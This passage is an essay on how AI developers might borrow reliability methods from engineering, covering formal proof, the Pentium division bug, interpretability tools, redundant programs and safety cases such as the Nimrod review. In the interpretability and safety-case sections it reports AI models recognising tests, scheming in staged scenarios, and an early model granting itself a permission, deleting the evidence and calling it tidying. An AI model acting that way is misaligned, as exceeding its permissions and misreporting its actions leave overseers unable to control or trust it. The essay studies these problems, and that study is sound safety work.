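There is little good evidence either way on how different the conditions will be. Developers could get more by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave and publishing the forecast before they test the model. Repeated accurate forecasts should make Yudkowsky and Soares less pessimistic, and repeated surprises should worry Christiano and OpenAI. But developers could check forecasts only up to the strongest model that people could safely test. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that his disagreements with other researchers might not be testable until a mistake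 would be fatal.

Even while that dispute continues, an assessor can ask which of a particular developer's planned steps nobody could undo, and what would happen if the developer's prediction about one of them were wrong. For most current uses of AI, the answer is reassuring because the company can withdraw the model. But it cannot withdraw a model whose internal settings it has published, since anyone may have kept a copy. It also cannot count on correcting agents that control the computers it would use to stop them.

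## Ask for evidence that does not come from tests

When a system has to work the first time, its makers need some reason for confidence besides tests. Engineers in other fields use theory, proof, backup systems and written safety arguments. Such evidence is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the tests do. If tests and a separate inspection each miss one dangerous fault in ten, together they miss one in 100, as long as the faults that escape the tests are no harder than others for the inspectors to find. If both miss the same faults, together they still miss one in ten.

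### Predicting a result before measuring it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes how they worked, though he does not claim to be an expert:

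- They state exactly what the device must do, such as measure a quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a given error.
- They list the conditions it will meet, including heat, vibration and people trying to make it fail.
- They calculate how the whole device will perform from the properties of its parts, allowing for parts that break.
- They take many measurements in tests and compare them with the calculations.
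- They test the complete device under realistic conditions if they can.

Engineers learn more from a test when they compare its measurements with their predictions than when they record only a pass or a fail. Suppose a shelf is allowed to sag by up to 10 millimetres under a full load, and the engineer's calculation predicts 4. If it sags by 7, it passes, but the engineer learns that the calculation is wrong before relying on it for a load that nobody can test. Nobody could rehearse the Parker sensor's flight through the Sun's atmosphere, but the sensor worked on the first attempt.

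AI researchers can also compare predictions with results, although their predictions are seldom so exact. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. This was good news about their behaviour, and it also showed that the common assumption that evaluation awareness makes models behave better in tests is unreliable.

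Engineers also leave a margin in case their calculations are somewhat wrong. Aircraft makers normally design a wing to survive one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. But a margin protects only against the kind of error its designers had in mind. When hot gas burned into a space shuttle O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius, NASA's managers called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission on the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that the design was flawed.

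An AI developer could leave a safety margin by strengthening its safeguards when a model reaches half the score at which evaluators think it would become dangerous. But nobody knows how quickly the danger grows with the score, so this margin may be too small.

### Can anyone write the requirements for an AI?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thinks AI safety researchers should adopt the practices of other engineers. According to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he wrote in March 2021 that finding hazards, ranking them and explaining the analysis clearly to others had to become the norm. He called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes very clever people had ever made. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody working on AGI alignment wanted to write a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave in each area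 of use and how much error was acceptable.

Byrnes agrees that AGI will eventually need something like these practices, and blames OpenAI and its competitors for racing ahead without them. But he doesn't think anyone can write the specification. A bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge should do, whereas people will want an AGI to start and run companies by itself, which requires doing things nobody has thought of yet. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him instructions for running a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist.

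However, a specification can leave the goal open and only rule out certain conduct. For example, the law forbids fraud but doesn't tell the founder of a company what to sell. Byrnes replies that an AI that followed only the letter of the rules would find loopholes, however long the list. He argues that if developers knew how to make an AI follow the spirit of the rules, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

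Written rules are more useful for present models than this reply suggests. People disagree about what counts as a bad thing, and a detailed document gives the people who train, test and use a model the same standard for judging its answers. One reader of Byrnes's essay points out that writing such documents is already a large part of AI companies' safety work. Another suggests specifying the outcomes to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, much as STPA does.

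A third reader proposes aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single model response resist certain attacks 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. That is better than nothing, but it does not show how the car will handle at high speed in cold rain. The approach is well worth the effort for systems that work within limits someone can write down, but it could not support a claim about an AI that runs a company by itself for years.

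### The Pentium's missing table entries

When engineers can state a requirement exactly, they may be able to prove that a design meets it. The requirement for division is very clear, and chip makers became much more interested in such proofs after an expensive division error in a chip.

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was adding up fractions based on prime numbers when he found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. With random numbers, it made an error about once in nine billion divisions. By the rule of three, a tester would need 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 divisions a day.

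But people don't divide random numbers. After a calculation, a computer may store 3 as a number slightly below 3, such as 2.9999995. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gives an estimated error rate of one in 200,000 for such divisors. At that rate, 900 divisions a day would produce an error about every seven months. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt put the rate at one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips, which cost it $475 million.

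The Pentium did long division, but each digit of the answer could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the chip found the next digit in a table. If r is the current remainder, d is the divisor and q is the digit, the next remainder is

4r − qd.

The method works as long as the remainder stays between −⅔d and ⅔d:

- At the upper limit, r is ⅔d, so 4r is 2⅔d.
- The table should then give 2, which leaves 2⅔d − 2d = ⅔d, still within the limit.
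- In a few places near this edge, the Pentium's table gave 0. That left a remainder of about 2⅔d, four times the limit, and no later digit was large enough to correct it.

Intel said that a script error had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) examines the chip itself and finds 16 missing entries, five of which could cause wrong answers. It traces them to a mathematical mistake in defining the table. *The Pentium Problem* mentions a claim that someone had written a faulty proof that the chip would never use these entries. If so, the proof helped cause the fault, which is a good reason to have a computer check each step of a proof.

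To prove the table correct, engineers show that each entry's digit keeps the next remainder within the limit for every remainder and divisor that can lead to that entry. A remainder that starts within the limit then stays within it at every step, whatever numbers the chip divides. Checking the 2,048 entries this way covers more divisions than anyone could test.

In 1995 researchers produced a computer-checked proof that the division program of the K5, a chip made by Intel's rival AMD, was correct. Intel adopted such methods, known as formal verification, for its own arithmetic circuits. By the time of its Core i7 processors, formal verification was the main check on the part of the chip that does the calculations and had replaced much of the usual testing.

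### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the requirement that someone wrote down, and it depends on the assumptions behind that requirement. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a group of attacks that worked on processors whose arithmetic was correct. Attackers could work out secret data from how long certain operations took. A proof that a processor gives the right answer does not cover how long it takes, so it could not rule out these attacks.

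Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks. In 2017 a team did this for a set of networks, each with only 300 artificial neurons, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. The team could write the requirements as inequalities. For example, if another aircraft was far away and much slower, the network's score for one of its possible recommendations had to stay below a fixed number.

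Nobody can write a similar inequality for "do not help anyone make a poison", because whether a paragraph about chemistry helps depends on what the reader already knows and intends to do. The size of general-purpose AI models is also a problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to struggle with these models, since engineers have long doubted that such methods are practical even for more modest software.

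Proof is more useful for the systems around a model. If engineers prove that a payment program never releases more than a set amount, the limit holds whatever the model does, as long as it cannot alter the program or send money another way.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can look for evidence about a model in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information in them.

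Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the method detected more than 5 per cent of the time that the model recognised the test. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned that it was being tested.

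The method can also reveal concealment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked. It then removed the evidence and described the removal as harmless tidying, but the description of its activations was "cleanup to avoid detection".

These descriptions can be wrong. Training rewards a description if the second copy can reconstruct the activations from it, even if a person would misread it. The copy that writes the descriptions starts out identical to the model under study, so it may share some of that model's faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples by other methods. Researchers also don't know how much the descriptions leave out, so they can conclude more from a mention of deception than from its absence.

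Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

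Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, it makes sense to investigate when they show something worrying, and to keep the other safeguards even when they don't.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a combination may be, provided its members do not all fail together. Ariane 5's identical backup failed for the same reason as the active unit. A possible remedy is to have different people write several programs for the same job, an idea called N-version programming that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978. Three programs calculate each answer, and the system accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. If each program fails on one input in 1,000,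 and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The experimenters accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, failing on average on about one input in 1,400. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 130 expected if their failures had been independent.

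The students had not copied from one another, but they found the same parts of the problem difficult. Different mistakes also sometimes made their programs fail on the same input.

Redundancy can still help. If shared failures are ten times as common as independence predicts, the three programs in the example will fail together on about 3 inputs in 100,000, which is still about 33 times less often than one program fails. But engineers cannot claim the full benefit of independence without evidence that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

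Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of the same program. Shape of Code notes that AI models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun to experiment with generating many versions. How much this improves reliability depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even between models with different designs from different companies. This study and Knight and Leveson's both show that developing systems separately does not guarantee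 independent errors. The two experiments measured different things, so we cannot use them to judge whether AI models share more mistakes than the students did.

The same is true of safeguards. OpenAI now uses several layers of protection, including sandboxes and monitoring, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. The layers may still share a weakness, for example if an agent and its monitor are versions of the same model.

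A developer can measure how often two safeguards miss the same misbehaviour by planting examples and recording which ones each safeguard misses. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of them and human reviewers also miss 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, about 1 per cent will get past both. If 8 per cent get past both, the reviewers add little protection, and improving the monitor in the same way as before may not help much.

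### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In a safety case, engineers state their claim, identify the hazards, explain how they control each one, and cite evidence that the controls work.

Suppose a small firm wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A very short safety case might look like this:

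| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot pay out more than £10,000 by mistake in a month |
| Hazards | It pays a forged invoice, or pays the same invoice repeatedly |
| Control | The bank refuses any payment that would take the agent's daily total above £300 |
| Argument | A month has at most 31 days, and 31 × £300 = £9,300 |
| Evidence | The bank's written confirmation of the limit, a trial in which it refused a larger payment, and records showing that the agent has no access to the settings |

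This argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well. It also makes weaknesses easier for a critic to find. They could point out that the agent might persuade an employee to raise the limit, which the evidence doesn't rule out. The firm would then have to add another control or make a weaker claim.

### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review, concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, should have identified this danger.

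Haddon-Cave found that people working on the safety case believed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The service record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the RAF had added in-flight refuelling only in the 1980s.

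Feakins and colleagues cite this review when they warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to approve a decision already made. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", to encourage authors to look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. The Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, but asking someone outside the project to attack the argument would serve much the same purpose.

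### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. In older industries, engineers start the case while designing a system, so that the hazards they find can change the design, and they update the case until the system goes out of service. Most of the AI safety cases the paper examines instead justify releasing a finished model because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft maker would have to explain which design decisions made a crash unlikely, as well as show that its test aircraft had not crashed.

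The paper also finds weak reasoning within the arguments. One published template goes straight from the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim. A model might fail a set of hacking tasks because it lacks the skill, because the tasks are faulty or because it did not try. The safety case has to explain why lack of skill is the right conclusion.

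Feakins and colleagues give their own example for the claim that a frontier model will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazards. The model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it could be deceptively aligned, which means it hides its real aims by behaving well. For each hazard, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. For instance, a developer might keep some dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use it.

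Even so, much of the evidence comes from tests. The paper cites a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research that training reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggests that a developer might accept the remaining risk. Those percentages come from staged scenarios, and part of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests. A safety case can expose this weakness but can't remove it.

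Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, would rather have developers publish risk reports than safety cases. He thinks safety cases have a bad effect on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The Nimrod's safety case supports his concern. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

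### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has partly answered the criticism that AI safety cases start too late. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, block a model that recognises tests too often, and store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them. The guidelines do not cover use by the company's staff or the public.

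In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that this slows releases, and it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases, and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

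Much depends on who can reject a safety case. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Anthropic asked METR to review part of its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's report, and that the company could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

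Reviewers who see only the finished safety case can find gaps in its reasoning, but they cannot check whether the evidence is sound or complete. Reviewers of the Nimrod safety case would have needed to see the list of open hazards and inspect the aircraft. An assessor of an AI system can ask which hazards are still open, who agreed to accept them, and what finding would have stopped the release. If nobody can name such a finding, the company may have decided to release the system before anyone wrote the safety case.
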